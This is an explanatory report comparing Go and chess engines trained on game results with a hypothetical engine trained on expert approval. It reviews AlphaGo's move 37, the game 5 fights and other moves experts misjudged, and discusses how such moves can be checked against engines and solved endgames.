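# Engine moves that experts misjudged, and how a Go or chess program trained on expert approval would have fared

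## How does training on wins differ from training on expert approval?

Go and chess programs, known as engines, have long been stronger than the best human players. The most famous, DeepMind's AlphaGo, beat Lee Sedol, a winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one in March 2016. In that match and since, engines have played moves that strong players first thought were mistakes and later admired. The usual example is AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game against Lee.

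AlphaGo owed much of its strength to a training signal that depended only on who won, not on what anyone thought of its moves. DeepMind could in principle have asked expert players to judge the program's play and rewarded it for their approval, much as the makers of chatbots now do. Whether such a program would have found move 37 is a separate question from whether it could have outplayed its judges, though people often treat them as the same. Both answers depend on the details of training. In this report, *win reward* means a reward that depends only on the result of the finished game, and *approval reward* means a reward that depends on how good a human judge, or *rater*, says a move, a position or a game is.

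### The two games

In Go, Black and White take turns placing a stone on one of the 361 crossings of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones stay on the board unless the opponent captures them by filling every empty point that touches them. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins, and a win by half a point counts the same as a win by fifty. In chess, the aim is checkmate, an attack on the enemy king that the king cannot escape, and games between strong players often end in a draw.

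A sacrifice is a move that deliberately gives something up, such as a pawn or a piece in chess or a group of stones in Go, in return for something harder to count, such as an attack or better-placed pieces. The loss is immediate, but the gain may take twenty moves to appear, or never appear, so a sound sacrifice and a blunder can look alike when they are played.

Go players hold ranks. Learners climb through the kyu grades, then the amateur dan grades, and professionals have a dan scale of their own that ends at 9. Fan Hui, the European champion whom an early AlphaGo beat 5–0 in October 2015, was a professional 2 dan. For finer measurement, both games use Elo ratings, numbers whose differences predict results:

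P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(b) − R(a))/400))

A lead of 230 points gives a 79% chance of winning and corresponds to roughly one amateur dan, according to Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, the paper that introduced AlphaGo. (They print the formula with *e* where it has 10 here, but their 79% comes out only with 10.)

Chess and Go involve no chance or hidden information, so every position has a definite value under perfect play. In principle, a computer could find that value by following every line to the end, but there are far too many lines to finish. Silver and colleagues estimate that a typical chess position has about 35 legal moves and a game lasts about 80 moves; for Go the figures are 250 and 150. These figures imply some 10¹²³ possible sequences in chess and 10³⁶⁰ in Go. The exceptions are positions with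 very few pieces left. Chess programmers have worked backwards from every possible ending with six pieces or fewer, and some with seven, and stored the best move for each (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). Nearly everywhere else, the grandmaster and the engine both have only estimates, so when they disagree about a move, there is no known correct answer to check against.

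### How AlphaGo and AlphaZero learned from results

*Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) describes the two parts that game programs have had since the 1950s. A search looks ahead through possible moves and replies, and an evaluation scores the positions where the search stops. People wrote the evaluation by hand for Deep Blue, the program that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. AlphaGo got its evaluation from neural networks, which are large formulas with millions of adjustable numbers that a training procedure tunes on examples. Its *policy network* gave each legal move in a position a probability, and its *value network* estimated the chance of winning from that position.

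The search combined these by running many simulated continuations from the current position. At each step of a simulation, the program took the move with the highest sum of its average evaluation so far and a bonus. The bonus was proportional to the policy network's probability for the move and shrank each time a simulation chose that move. When a simulation reached a new position, the program evaluated it with both the value network and a *rollout*, a fast playout to the end of the game. It averaged the two results and credited the average to every move along the path. When time ran out, it played the move that the simulations had visited most. The policy network therefore guided which moves the search tried first, but the program could still choose a move with a low probability if the positions that followed kept evaluating well.

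Silver and colleagues first trained a policy network only to imitate human players. It learned to predict the human's move in each of about 29 million positions, taken from 160,000 games by players ranked 6 to 9 dan on an internet Go server. On positions held back for testing, it predicted the human's move correctly 57% of the time.

The next stage was *self-play*, in which the network played against earlier versions of itself and learned from the results. This is a form of reinforcement learning, which *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes as learning through repeated trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. AlphaGo's reward was zero for every move until the game ended, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. After each batch of games, the training procedure made all the winner's moves a little more probable and all the loser's a little less probable, whether or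 not each move was good. A single game is therefore a poor guide to which moves were good, but over 1.28 million games the training could distinguish moves that helped to win from those that merely appeared in the same games. After one day, the network beat the imitator it had started from in more than 80% of their games.

The value network was trained last, and it learned to predict the winner from 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game. The researchers had first trained it on whole games between humans, but it memorised the results instead of learning to judge positions.

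Even after self-play had produced a stronger network, Silver and colleagues used the one that imitated human players to propose moves inside AlphaGo's search, because it worked better there. They guessed that people consider a wider spread of promising moves. AlphaGo therefore looked first at the moves a strong human would consider, then chose among what it found using an evaluation learned from wins. According to Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the version that beat Lee Sedol was built similarly, but with larger networks and a value network that learned from games the complete program had played against itself.

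AlphaGo learned from human moves, but it never learned from human ratings of its own moves. The two are easy to confuse because both count as "human data". A program that imitates experts learns which moves strong players made in other games, while a program trained on approval plays its own moves and learns what strong players think of them.

AlphaZero, the successor that DeepMind presented in December 2017, dropped the human games as well. Silver, Hubert and colleagues gave it the rules and a single network, filled with random numbers, that produced both move probabilities *p* and a value *v*. The program played itself, running 800 simulations before each move, and the rules scored each finished game *z* as −1, 0 or +1. Training then adjusted the network to make this quantity small:

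(z − v)² − π · log p

π is the share of the simulations that went to each move. The first part pulls the value towards the actual result, and the second pulls the move probabilities towards the search's choices. A further small term keeps the network's numbers from growing too large. The loop works because search picks better moves than the network does alone, so the network improves by copying the search's choices, and the improved network then makes the next search better. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) describes the same cycle in the Go-only program that came just before, with each round making the program slightly stronger.

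AlphaZero trained for nine hours on thousands of specialised chips, playing 44 million games of chess against itself. It then played a 100-game match against Stockfish, a champion engine whose evaluation people had written and tuned by hand, and won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. Imitation alone does worse, at least in Go. Silver and colleagues trained a copy of AlphaGo Zero's network on human games. This copy predicted human moves better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught player was beating it within a day.

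### How approval training works

The standard recipe for approval training comes from Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, who wanted to teach simulated robots and Atari players to do things for which nobody could easily write down a score, such as a backflip. Three processes run side by side:

1. The agent acts, and ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts it to collect as much predicted reward as possible.
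2. The system picks pairs of short clips from the agent's behaviour and shows them to a person, who marks which is better, or calls them equal, or declines to compare them.
3. A *reward model*, a network that predicts the rater's judgements, adjusts to fit all the comparisons so far, and its predictions are the reward in process 1.

The reward model is needed because people are too slow to rate everything the program does. The raters in those experiments took three to five seconds to compare a typical pair. At three seconds a move and about 80 moves a game, one person would need more than 300 years without sleep to rate the chess that AlphaZero played in nine hours. With a reward model, the raters had to judge less than 1% of what the agent did.

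They compared clips instead of marking them out of ten because comparison comes more easily. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the same reason and adds that comparisons are often the more reliable of the two. To turn comparisons into a score, the recipe uses a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model, after two statisticians who published it in 1952. It supposes that each option has a hidden score *r*, and that

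P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a)))

Suppose *a* is a solid, ordinary Go move and *b* is a strange-looking sacrifice in the same position, and raters prefer *a* in 90 comparisons out of 100. Any two scores fit this result if r(a) is 2.2 higher than r(b), such as r(a) = 2.2 and r(b) = 0, since 1/(1 + exp(−2.2)) is 0.90. Adding ten to both scores would not change the predicted preference, because the formula uses only their difference.

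As Christiano and colleagues point out, this works like Elo, where a player who wins 90% of games against another is rated about 380 points higher. The curve has the same shape, but *r* is based on raters' choices instead of games won. An agent trained on this reward model receives 2.2 more reward for the solid move than for the sacrifice, even if the sacrifice would win every game.

Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the rater answered at random, since people sometimes make mistakes even when one option is plainly better. *RENEW* (2026), a paper on repairing the simulators in which agents train, still uses the formula.

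### Four choices that the recipe leaves open

The designers of a Go program trained on approval would have to decide whether raters judge single moves, positions or whole games. The researcher Andrej Karpathy once imagined a version of AlphaGo in which people would choose between pairs of board positions. Christiano and colleagues found that raters took hardly longer to judge clips of a second or two than single frames, and that the clips taught the agent considerably more. With whole games, the two kinds of reward can become the same, because a rater who always prefers the game the agent won is in effect rewarding wins. Christiano and colleagues did something close to this in some of their runs, replacing the human with a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true score. Using comparisons and a reward model therefore ties an agent to someone's taste only if the judgements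 reflect that taste.

The timing of the rating matters as much. The reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton call a rating a *prejudgement* if it is given before the consequences of a move are known. A *hindsight rating* comes from someone who has seen how the game went. The two would probably agree on most moves. They are most likely to differ on a sacrifice, where the loss comes before the benefit. Someone rating an Atari clip already sees a little of what an action led to, but a second of play shows almost none of a move's consequences in Go.

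Approval training also varies in who or what does the rating. Christiano and colleagues hired contractors who read a description of one or two sentences before they started. A Go program's makers might prefer a 9 dan professional, or a panel of them, and give each one an hour per position and a spare board for trying out moves. The rater can also be an AI model. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) uses one that reads images and text to compare a robot arm's attempts at a task, in pairs or in larger groups. A rater's aids can bring game results into the ratings indirectly, since a professional who checks each move with a strong modern engine before rating it passes on what that engine learned from winning.

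The last choice is whether the agent searches. Without search, an agent that learned from ratings of single moves can at best play the move its raters would rate highest. An agent that learned from ratings of positions can use the reward model where AlphaGo used its value network, look ten moves ahead, and steer for positions that the raters would like but would not have known how to reach. In tests by Silver and colleagues, AlphaGo Zero's network had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it simply played its most probable move, and 5,185 when it used search. At that gap, the Elo formula predicts that the network without search would win about one game in 200,000. A search that runs deep enough also reaches finished games, and the designer has to decide whether to score those final positions with the reward model or by the rules. If the designer uses the rules, the program is again rewarded partly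 for winning, at least near the end of the game.

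## Which engine moves did experts first call mistakes?

Most of the documented cases come from AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol in March 2016 and its games over the following year. The first reactions to move 37 are less clear than is usually claimed, and few of the recorded remarks call it a bad move.

### Move 37

AlphaGo played Black in the second game, on 10 March, and its play was odd from the start. Kierulf (2016), in *AlphaGo Don’t Care*, a blog post written the same day, gives two early examples. At move 13 AlphaGo played away from the bottom of the board, where professionals would have extended first. At move 15 it threatened to cut White's stones apart, which players usually do much later in the game. Near the end of the first hour, it left its stones in the lower half of the board and played in a largely open area on the right, diagonally below a single white stone.

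Go players call this a shoulder hit. The attacker places a stone diagonally against an enemy stone, on the side nearer the centre. The defender usually answers by pushing along the edge and collects territory there, while the attacker gets a line of stones facing the middle. The trade gets worse for the attacker farther from the edge. A stone on the third line has two points between it and the edge, and a stone on the fourth line has three, so letting the defender push along the fourth line gives away 50% more territory than on the third. Lee's stone was on the fourth line, so AlphaGo's was on the fifth. David Silver, who was in Seoul with the DeepMind team, said in an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues that players learn from a very young age to play shoulder hits only on the third or fourth line.

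The rule had exceptions even among humans. In *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind*, a Go forum thread started that day, Robert Jasiek pointed out that the 9 dan professional Takemiya used to play from as high as the sixth line when building a huge centre, and let his opponents have territory on the fourth. Jasiek thought Takemiya would have approved of AlphaGo's move.

The commentators on DeepMind's English broadcast were Michael Redmond, a 9 dan professional, and Chris Garlock, the managing editor of a Go magazine. A reporter at the match wrote that one English-language commentator called move 37 "a very surprising move", and that the other chuckled and replied, "I thought it was a mistake." The reporter named neither, but described the first as a very talented player, which fits Redmond better than Garlock. The most quoted verdict on the move may therefore have come from the weaker player. Redmond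 told the American Go E-Journal the next day that the move "really took me by surprise", and did not say he had thought it bad. He may have been more doubtful at the time. An amateur who watched the stream describes him putting the stone on the demonstration board and then moving it somewhere else, as if someone had entered it wrongly.

Several other people suspected an accident. Silver says that players wondered whether Aja Huang, the DeepMind team member placing AlphaGo's stones on the board, had made a mistake. Quartz's *It’s not a human move*, published on the day of the third game, reports that some had taken the move for a glitch. In DeepMind's London office, Lucas Baker was explaining the game to colleagues when the stone appeared. Marc Lanctot, who was in the room, recalls that Baker was taken aback, paused, and then said that he would not expect to see the move in a human game. The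 group spent the next hour or two trying to work out AlphaGo's plan, according to Lanctot's account, which Dharna and colleagues were the first to publish. All these people either doubted that the program had meant to play the move or could not judge it, so their reactions were not considered verdicts that the move was poor.

The closest thing to considered professional criticism of move 37 is a rumour. A poster in the forum thread had read that Gu Li, one of China's leading players, and other Chinese professionals had laughed at one of AlphaGo's moves and rated it at the level of a 4 or 5 dan professional, and asked whether this was the same move. Another poster replied that Gu Li might have to think again, but nobody produced the original remark or showed that it was about move 37.

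Lee left the playing room for some minutes and spent nearly 15 minutes of his two hours on his reply. At the press conference, he said that the result had left him speechless and that he had never felt ahead, but he was talking about the whole game rather than a single move.

Fan Hui, who had lost to AlphaGo in October and had advised DeepMind since, was also at the match. He told the reporter that the move had seemed odd at first, but that after about ten seconds he saw how it worked with the 18 black stones already on the board. "So beautiful," he kept saying. His change of mind, often told as the moment when an expert recognised the move's quality, is a poor guide to what a professional new to AlphaGo would have said before seeing the result, because he described it after AlphaGo had won and he had spent five months playing against the program.

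By that evening most comments were admiring. Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016), a log of the match, quotes Redmond praising the "great beauty" of AlphaGo's opening. The next day he called the game exquisite. Commentators disagreed more about why AlphaGo had won. Redmond thought Lee had a good chance until the middle game and then played a few slack moves, while the Korean commentator Yoo Changhyuk, also a 9 dan, blamed Lee's mistakes in overtime. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, said in American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol* (2016) that AlphaGo was already confident of winning halfway through, when the professional commentators could not tell who was ahead. Kierulf credited the shoulder hit with making AlphaGo's early moves in that area work, and counted ten points of territory there at the end.

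The stronger claim, that move 37 decided the game, comes mainly from DeepMind. In *From games to biology and beyond* (2026), Hassabis writes that professional commentators first thought the move was a mistake, but that about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win. A move can be good without deciding the game, though. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo, a later Go engine, rated the same shoulder hit higher if another exchange was played first.

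### What "one in 10,000" measures

After the match, Google announced that move 37 had a 1 in 10,000 chance "of being played by a human". The figure is unrelated to the chance of winning, but people often repeat it without the quoted words, which makes the move sound like a wild gamble. Redmond heard that one of the programmers had found the figure in AlphaGo's files. It matches the output of the policy network. Chris Maddison of the AlphaGo team told the interviewer Haikara during the match that this network mimics the preferences of human experts.

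The network assigned a probability of one in 10,000 to a human playing this move. With 36 stones already on the board, about 325 points were empty, so choosing one at random would have produced the move about thirty times as often. The network had learned that players avoid this kind of move.

The figure is a network's estimate of how people play, not the result of giving the position to 10,000 players. The published version of that network had imitated amateurs, so its estimate is weaker evidence of what a professional of Lee's strength or Takemiya's taste would play. Fan Hui makes a stronger claim in Google Arts & Culture's *The story of AlphaGo*, where he says that no experienced human player would ever have played the move. But Lee himself played a move to which Google gave the same odds, move 78 in the fourth game, the only game he won.

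Such a low probability put the move at a disadvantage in AlphaGo's search, where a move at 30% starts with 3,000 times the bonus of a move at 0.01%. Redmond believed that move 37 was at the edge of what the search considered and rose to the top once AlphaGo had analysed the variations. In *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, Bailey (2017) infers from the published design that the move's estimated value must have been high enough to outweigh its low probability. Most of that value probably came from the value network, which had learned from self-play, because AlphaGo's fast playouts were also based on human games. Bailey found nothing in the design that guarantees the search will consider every legal move, so it could have missed this one. A second AlphaGo trained in the same way might never have tried such moves against itself, and so might never have learned their value.

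This is inferred from a paper rather than the match logs, but it fits the announced figure. The part of AlphaGo trained to imitate people nearly ruled out the move, but the part trained on results brought it back into consideration.

### The group that died in game 5

In the last game of the match, AlphaGo, playing White, cut into Black's position at move 48, and a group of white stones died in the fight that followed. Redmond said afterwards that move 48 "looked like a mistake", similar to the one that had just lost AlphaGo the fourth game. Google wrote in its log that an early move that looked like a mistake could have been a creative and effective new one.

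*Game 5*, Fan's (2016) commentary with analysis from the Chinese world champions Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang, places the trouble ten moves later. By move 57, many of the live commentators had found a continuation that left Black in difficulty. AlphaGo instead played move 58, Black answered with 59, and AlphaGo's group died. Fan calls this a foolish choice for anyone looking for the best move. But when he checked the program's data, he found that AlphaGo's *win rate*, its estimate of its chance of winning, had barely changed.

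The dead stones still had some use. At move 60 AlphaGo, playing White, made a move in the corner on the other side that Black could have refuted earlier. The refutation no longer worked because one of the resulting lines would have brought the dead group back to life. By move 68 AlphaGo had taken a large profit along the bottom, and its win rate had risen from 56% at move 26 to above 70%. Lee resigned at move 280.

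Fan's verdict on this fight is mixed, although some retellings treat it as a second move 37. He thinks AlphaGo may have sacrificed the white stones deliberately, but also that it may have missed a chance to finish the game there. He attributes the win partly to Lee, who he thinks played too safely at move 79 because he felt so far ahead after capturing the stones. AlphaGo's steady win rate is also weak evidence that it played well, because any error in the program's judgment of the position would have affected its win rate too. The experts who saw a mistake in this fight were probably partly right.

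At move 40 of the same game, AlphaGo jumped towards the centre and loosely connected its groups on the two sides of the board. Fan writes that the move was beyond what the experts had imagined, but that they all agreed it was right once they saw it. A rater who reacted like that would have given the move a high score. So for approval training, it matters less whether experts could have found a move than whether they can see its point when they see it played.

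### Winning by less

Because AlphaGo's reward did not depend on the margin of victory, the program sometimes chose moves that a player who counts points would rate poorly. Suppose White is ahead and can either keep a twelve-point lead with a 3% risk of losing, or simplify the game, giving up ten of those points to cut the risk to 1%. A program trained on results should simplify, but a strong human looking for the best move on the board may think that doing so wastes ten points.

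Fan describes choices of this kind in game 5. At move 91 Black pushed into the centre, where AlphaGo, playing White, could have built a large territory. AlphaGo did not defend it. It made some exchanges at the bottom, then played a solid one-space jump at move 100. Its estimated win rate was 84% at move 90 and 86% at move 106, so by its own estimate, leaving the centre open had not hurt its chances. When the endgame began about forty moves later, AlphaGo had a small lead, which it kept to the end.

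Fan took the jump at move 100 as a sign that the program estimated a high chance of winning, rather than as an error. That was a reasonable reading for someone who knew how the program worked and could look up its win rate. A professional without that knowledge or access, asked which of two positions held more points for White, could easily have preferred the greedier one. Unlike the disagreement over move 37, this one could arise without the expert misjudging the position, because the expert would be comparing points and the program was trained to win.

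### Moves that the textbooks had ruled out

In the cases so far, someone reacted to a particular move after it was played. AlphaGo's later novelties were moves that had been considered mistakes for generations before the program played them. *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017) describes three of them. Baker and Fan were both working with DeepMind, so this is an insider account.

The best-known example is the early 3-3 invasion, in which a player enters a corner at the point on the third line from each edge. The invader gets the corner, and the opponent gets a wall facing the rest of the board. Players had long considered the standard sequence unsuitable for the opening, because the wall is worth too much while most of the board is still empty. AlphaGo invaded early but left out the last few exchanges of the sequence, which make the corner safe but also complete the wall. This leaves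 the corner a little less secure and gives the opponent only moderate influence.

The old verdict condemned a sequence that AlphaGo did not play either, so it was not simply wrong. If experts erred, it was in applying that verdict to every early invasion. By April 2017 the idea of invading early had caused a great stir among professionals, and at least one had tried it in an official game.

In the second case, AlphaGo came closer to breaking a rule outright. Go players say there is influence on the fourth line and territory on the third, but only defeat on the second. In one game AlphaGo played six stones along the second line, which gained it four points of territory and gave White strength and influence. Baker and Fan think most players would instantly reject this sequence. AlphaGo played it anyway to keep White's stones apart, then wore down White's influence from above and below and reached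 a winning position.

The third comes from the Magic Sword, a famously complicated family of corner sequences. AlphaGo often played a variation that most players would not have considered, taking territory but being shut in behind a powerful wall. It then approached the wall from outside, which makes sense if the wall is weaker than it looks and might even be open to attack. Kim Jiseok, one of Korea's top professionals, played the same variation in a tournament and won.

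Professionals began to question such rules during the match with Lee. After the fourth game, Song Taegon, a 9 dan commentating in Korean, said that people were rethinking moves they had regarded as bad. Silver later said that AlphaGo Zero, the version that learned without human games, rediscovered the standard human corner sequences in training and then dropped some in favour of its own, which professionals went on to study and adopt.

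These rules matter more for approval training than the confusion over move 37 does. A commentator startled by one move may think better of it ten minutes later, but a rule that every professional learned as a child would affect every rater in the same way, in thousands of positions that nobody had looked at individually.

### AlphaZero's chess

Hassabis, who heads the company that built AlphaZero, says the program found interesting new strategies in chess even though players had already analysed the game very heavily with engines such as Stockfish, which AlphaZero beat without losing a game. Unlike with move 37, he does not mention a grandmaster who first took one of AlphaZero's moves for a mistake. His account therefore supports the claim that AlphaZero played new ideas in chess, but not the claim that experts misjudged them.

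| Move | First verdict | Later verdict | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, game 2, move 37: fifth-line shoulder hit | "Very surprising"; one commentator "thought it was a mistake"; others suspected a misplaced stone | Redmond called the whole game exquisite the next day; DeepMind's co-founder calls the move decisive | American Go E-Journal; Hassabis |
| AlphaGo, game 5, moves 48 to 58: a white group dies | "Looked like a mistake" | Foolish as a local choice, but White was not behind; may have missed a quick win | Google; Fan |
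| AlphaGo, game 5, move 100: leaves the centre undefended | No verdict of "mistake" on record | A sign that the program was confident | Fan |
| AlphaGo, early 3-3 invasion | Standard sequence long thought unsuitable for the opening | A professional had tried the shortened version by April 2017 | Baker and Fan |
| AlphaGo, six stones on the second line | "Only defeat", by the proverb | Led to a winning position | Baker and Fan |
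| AlphaGo, Magic Sword variation | Most players would not have considered it | A top Korean professional won with it | Baker and Fan |
| AlphaZero, new strategies in chess | No verdict of "mistake" on record | Admiration | Hassabis |

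## How do we know whether the experts or the engine were right?

AlphaGo's win in the game where it played move 37 does not prove that the move was good, though many retellings treat it as proof. The game lasted 211 moves, and AlphaGo chose 106 of them. A player can make one poor move among a hundred good ones and still win, especially if the opponent errs too. Chris Maddison of the AlphaGo team told Haikara that it is generally quite difficult in Go to decide which moves are decisive.

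A small difference between two moves is hard to detect from the result of one game. Suppose one move wins 52% of games from a certain position and another wins 50%. A win is then only 1.04 times as likely after the better move, so one win is almost no evidence that the better move was played. We would need about 5,000 games from each move before the gap was twice the size of a typical chance fluctuation.

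### What "good" means

In *This 'n' that*, lightvector (David Wu, who created KataGo) points out that every game ends in a win or a loss under the rules that most Go engines use. By the standard of perfect play, a move is therefore a mistake only if it throws away a win. Oddly, this means that a player who is already losing cannot make a mistake, and that if twenty moves keep the win, all twenty are equally good.

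Strong players usually judge a move more practically, by whether it loses points or whether it lowers their chance of beating the person they are playing. An engine's win rate is also a practical measure, since it assumes the opponent is a copy of the engine. If the engine could calculate to the end of the game, its win rate would always be 0% or 100%. A win rate of 70% reflects uncertainty about the result, as Wu says in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*.

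### Tests from strongest to weakest

The best test is an exact solution, such as the chess tables that give the true result of every position with very few pieces. Endgame manuals long taught that a king and knight could draw against a king and two bishops by reaching a defensive set-up that Kling and Horwitz published in 1851. In 1983 Ken Thompson's tables showed that the bishops win, though it can take 66 moves.

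Grandmasters also make mistakes in endings where the theory is correct. In the late 1970s Walter Browne played with a queen against a rook, and Thompson's program defended using an endgame table. Browne could have won in 31 moves but failed to do so within the 50 that the rules allow. After two weeks of study he tried again from another position and succeeded on the fiftieth move.

Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan measured such errors on a much larger scale in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016). They took positions with six pieces or fewer from millions of games and counted a move as a blunder if it changed the result under perfect play. The difficulty of the position predicted blunders much better than the player's rating did. In some positions stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones, so using stronger players as raters would have made the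 judgements of those positions worse.

Programs have also played worse than their reputations suggested. The two top programs for Awari, an African game of sowing and capturing seeds, were reputed to play almost perfectly. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) reports that when Romein and Bal solved the game, they found that these programs had chosen a correct move only 82% and 87% of the time.

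Exact answers are rarer in Go. Wu believes the largest board anyone has fully solved is 5 by 5, or possibly 5 by 6. On the full board, solvers can handle only late endgames in which safe stones divide the rest of the board into small separate areas.

Where no exact answer exists, the next best test is to play the position out many times or have an engine analyze it for months. Backgammon players have long used the first method, called a rollout. Its result depends on who plays, because an error that both sides make will distort every game. Still, long analysis can correct both people and earlier programs. Wu ran KataGo for at least two months on the 7-by-7 and 8-by-8 boards. On 7 by 7, it confirmed many lines that people had worked out since the 1990s and also found a surprising move that gains Black a point under Japanese rules. An earlier computer analysis had marked Black's fifth move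 in one line as a mistake, but KataGo Books shows that Black still has several ways to win after it.

An ordinary engine analysis, which takes seconds or minutes, is weaker evidence. To measure how much weaker, Husna and Müller tested KataGo version 1.12.4 on 22 endgame puzzles from a book on the mathematics of Go. In each, White can win by half a point with perfect play. A strong KataGo network found a winning move 58% of the time without search, and 74% of the time with a small search of 100 simulated continuations. They then doubled the search ten times, to 102,400 simulations. The success rate rose at first and then fell. In one puzzle, KataGo found a winning move after about 1,600 simulations, then switched to a losing one as the search continued. In another, it spent nearly all its search on a losing move and never gave the only winning move even a 40% chance.

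The puzzles are deliberately hard, and with a half-point margin the smallest mistake loses the game, so these error rates can't be assumed to hold for ordinary positions. On an easier set, KataGo held the win in 91% of its games against the exact solver. But giving the same engine more time clearly doesn't guarantee the right answer.

Asking a second engine may not help either. If both engines learned in the same way, they may share the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. KataGo and nearly every other Go program tested misjudged groups of stones that loop back on themselves, and specially trained opponents used weaknesses of this kind to beat KataGo in more than 97% of games. Wu has since fixed most of the errors by adding many such positions to the training data, but he considers the underlying problem unsolved.

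The result of a single game comes last. For move 37 it was the only evidence anyone had on the day.

### Move 37 after KataGo

Nobody can solve the position in which AlphaGo played move 37, so the best available test is a stronger engine. Wu gave his reading of KataGo's analysis in *What was so great about move 37*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. Before any search, a recent KataGo network, trained on self-play, gives the move a probability of about 25%, which is 2,500 times the figure from AlphaGo's imitation of human players. KataGo's evaluation of the position hardly changes over the move and the two or three that follow. Lee's reply was fine, and both players had other options that were about equally good.

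Another contributor to the discussion, who also consulted KataGo, calls the move very good but not the best. This fits the 2019 review by AI Sensei, in which KataGo recommended another exchange first.

None of these accounts gives win rates for the alternatives or the number of continuations that KataGo examined. Wu does not name the network, and AI Sensei used a much earlier one. The evidence is therefore enough to reject the claim that move 37 was a blunder, but not enough to rank the move against the closest alternatives. Engines also deserve the most trust in positions like this one, which involved no sharp fight. Wu says that they are "fantastically good" when many plausible moves offer slightly different trade-offs, and weakest in sharp fights that demand exact calculation.

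The commentator who took the move for a mistake was probably wrong, and so are the people who say it won the game. If raters had steered a hypothetical AlphaGo trained on approval away from this one move, it could have played another about as good.

### Approval and disapproval, right and wrong

| | The move was sound | The move was a mistake, or did not work |
|---|---|---|
| **Experts disapproved** | AlphaGo's move 37 | AlphaGo's moves after Lee's move 78; Chinook's tenth move against Tinsley |
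| **Experts approved** | Most moves in strong games | Lee's move 78; Deep Blue's rook move |

In the fourth game AlphaGo, playing Black, was ahead when Lee wedged a white stone between black ones at move 78. American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol Notches Win Against AlphaGo in DeepMind Challenge Game 4* (2016) quotes Redmond calling the move "really brilliant" that day. *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* (Garlock, 2016) reports that by the next day Redmond had gone through the game carefully and become convinced that the move did not work.

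Some professionals had doubted the wedge from the start. In the forum thread *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* (apetresc, 2016), a strong British amateur noted that two professionals commentating for the American Go Association could not make it work against correct answers. He also passed on a report that Gu Li had called it divine. KataGo's later analysis supports the doubters. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020) reports that KataGo, in AlphaGo's place, would have kept a comfortable lead after move 78.

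If Lee was already losing, though, the wedge did not change the result under perfect play, and AlphaGo failed to answer it correctly. The admirers were wrong if they meant that the move refuted Black's position, but it worked very well as a practical try against AlphaGo.

AlphaGo's real mistake was its reply at move 79. Hassabis said that the program still estimated its chances of winning at about 70% then, and that the figure fell sharply only at move 87 (WGBH's *After three losses master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016)). Its estimates were therefore very unreliable for eight moves. It then made a string of moves that professionals took for plain errors, and they were right. A program trained only to win plays badly when almost every line loses, because its estimates no longer separate sensible moves from pointless ones. It may throw away points that a human would fight for.

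In an older case, an expert saw much further ahead than the program. In 1990 Marion Tinsley, who had lost only a handful of games of checkers in four decades, played an exhibition match against Chinook, a program by Jonathan Schaeffer's team at the University of Alberta. When Schaeffer made Chinook's tenth move in one game, Tinsley told him, "You're going to regret that." Schaeffer was unimpressed because the program's search showed Chinook ahead. Over the next moves, its evaluation fell to even and then to a disadvantage, and the team resigned on move 36. Schaeffer later wrote that Chinook would have had to look about 60 moves ahead to see that its tenth move lost. A rater like Tinsley would have given the program a better signal than its own evaluation did.

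Experts can also approve of a move because of who played it. Late in the first game of the 1997 match between Deep Blue and Kasparov, the computer was already losing when it made a puzzling rook move. Kasparov's team concluded that it had calculated twenty or more moves ahead and found every alternative worse. Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's builders, told the writer Nate Silver that a bug had kept the program from choosing a move, so it played one at random. Kasparov won that game but went into the next one overestimating how far ahead the computer could calculate. Raters who know that an agent is strong may likewise read good reasons into its mistakes.

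People who study engines for a living still make the opposite error. Nate Morse, an American Go teacher, reviewed a game that KataGo had played against itself and decided that it had missed a clever tactical move some 50 moves later. The person who had run the game showed him from its records that KataGo had found the tactic in advance and played into it anyway, as the most complicated way to avoid losing by a point. Morse tells the story in Lantz, *Go lives*, an interview about a match between KataGo and the world's top player.

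People seldom tell stories about sound moves that experts approved of. For example, few people remember Lee's reply to move 37, which KataGo also scores as best.

### Shin Jin-seo's win over KataGo

That July 2026 match might seem to undermine KataGo as a judge. Shin Jin-seo, ranked first in the world, lost the first game and won the next two. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reports that the South Korean news agency Yonhap took the result as evidence that people can still compete with top engines.

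The conditions strongly favoured Shin. He placed two stones before KataGo's first move, and KataGo got only half a point in compensation for starting second. Lantz and Morse put this advantage at about 18 points, and KataGo's estimate gave Shin a 99% chance of winning before the game began. He had five hours for his moves, while KataGo had to answer within 20 seconds each time. The organisers had also turned down the settings that make KataGo play more aggressively when it gives a handicap, and KataGo did not compute during Shin's turns.

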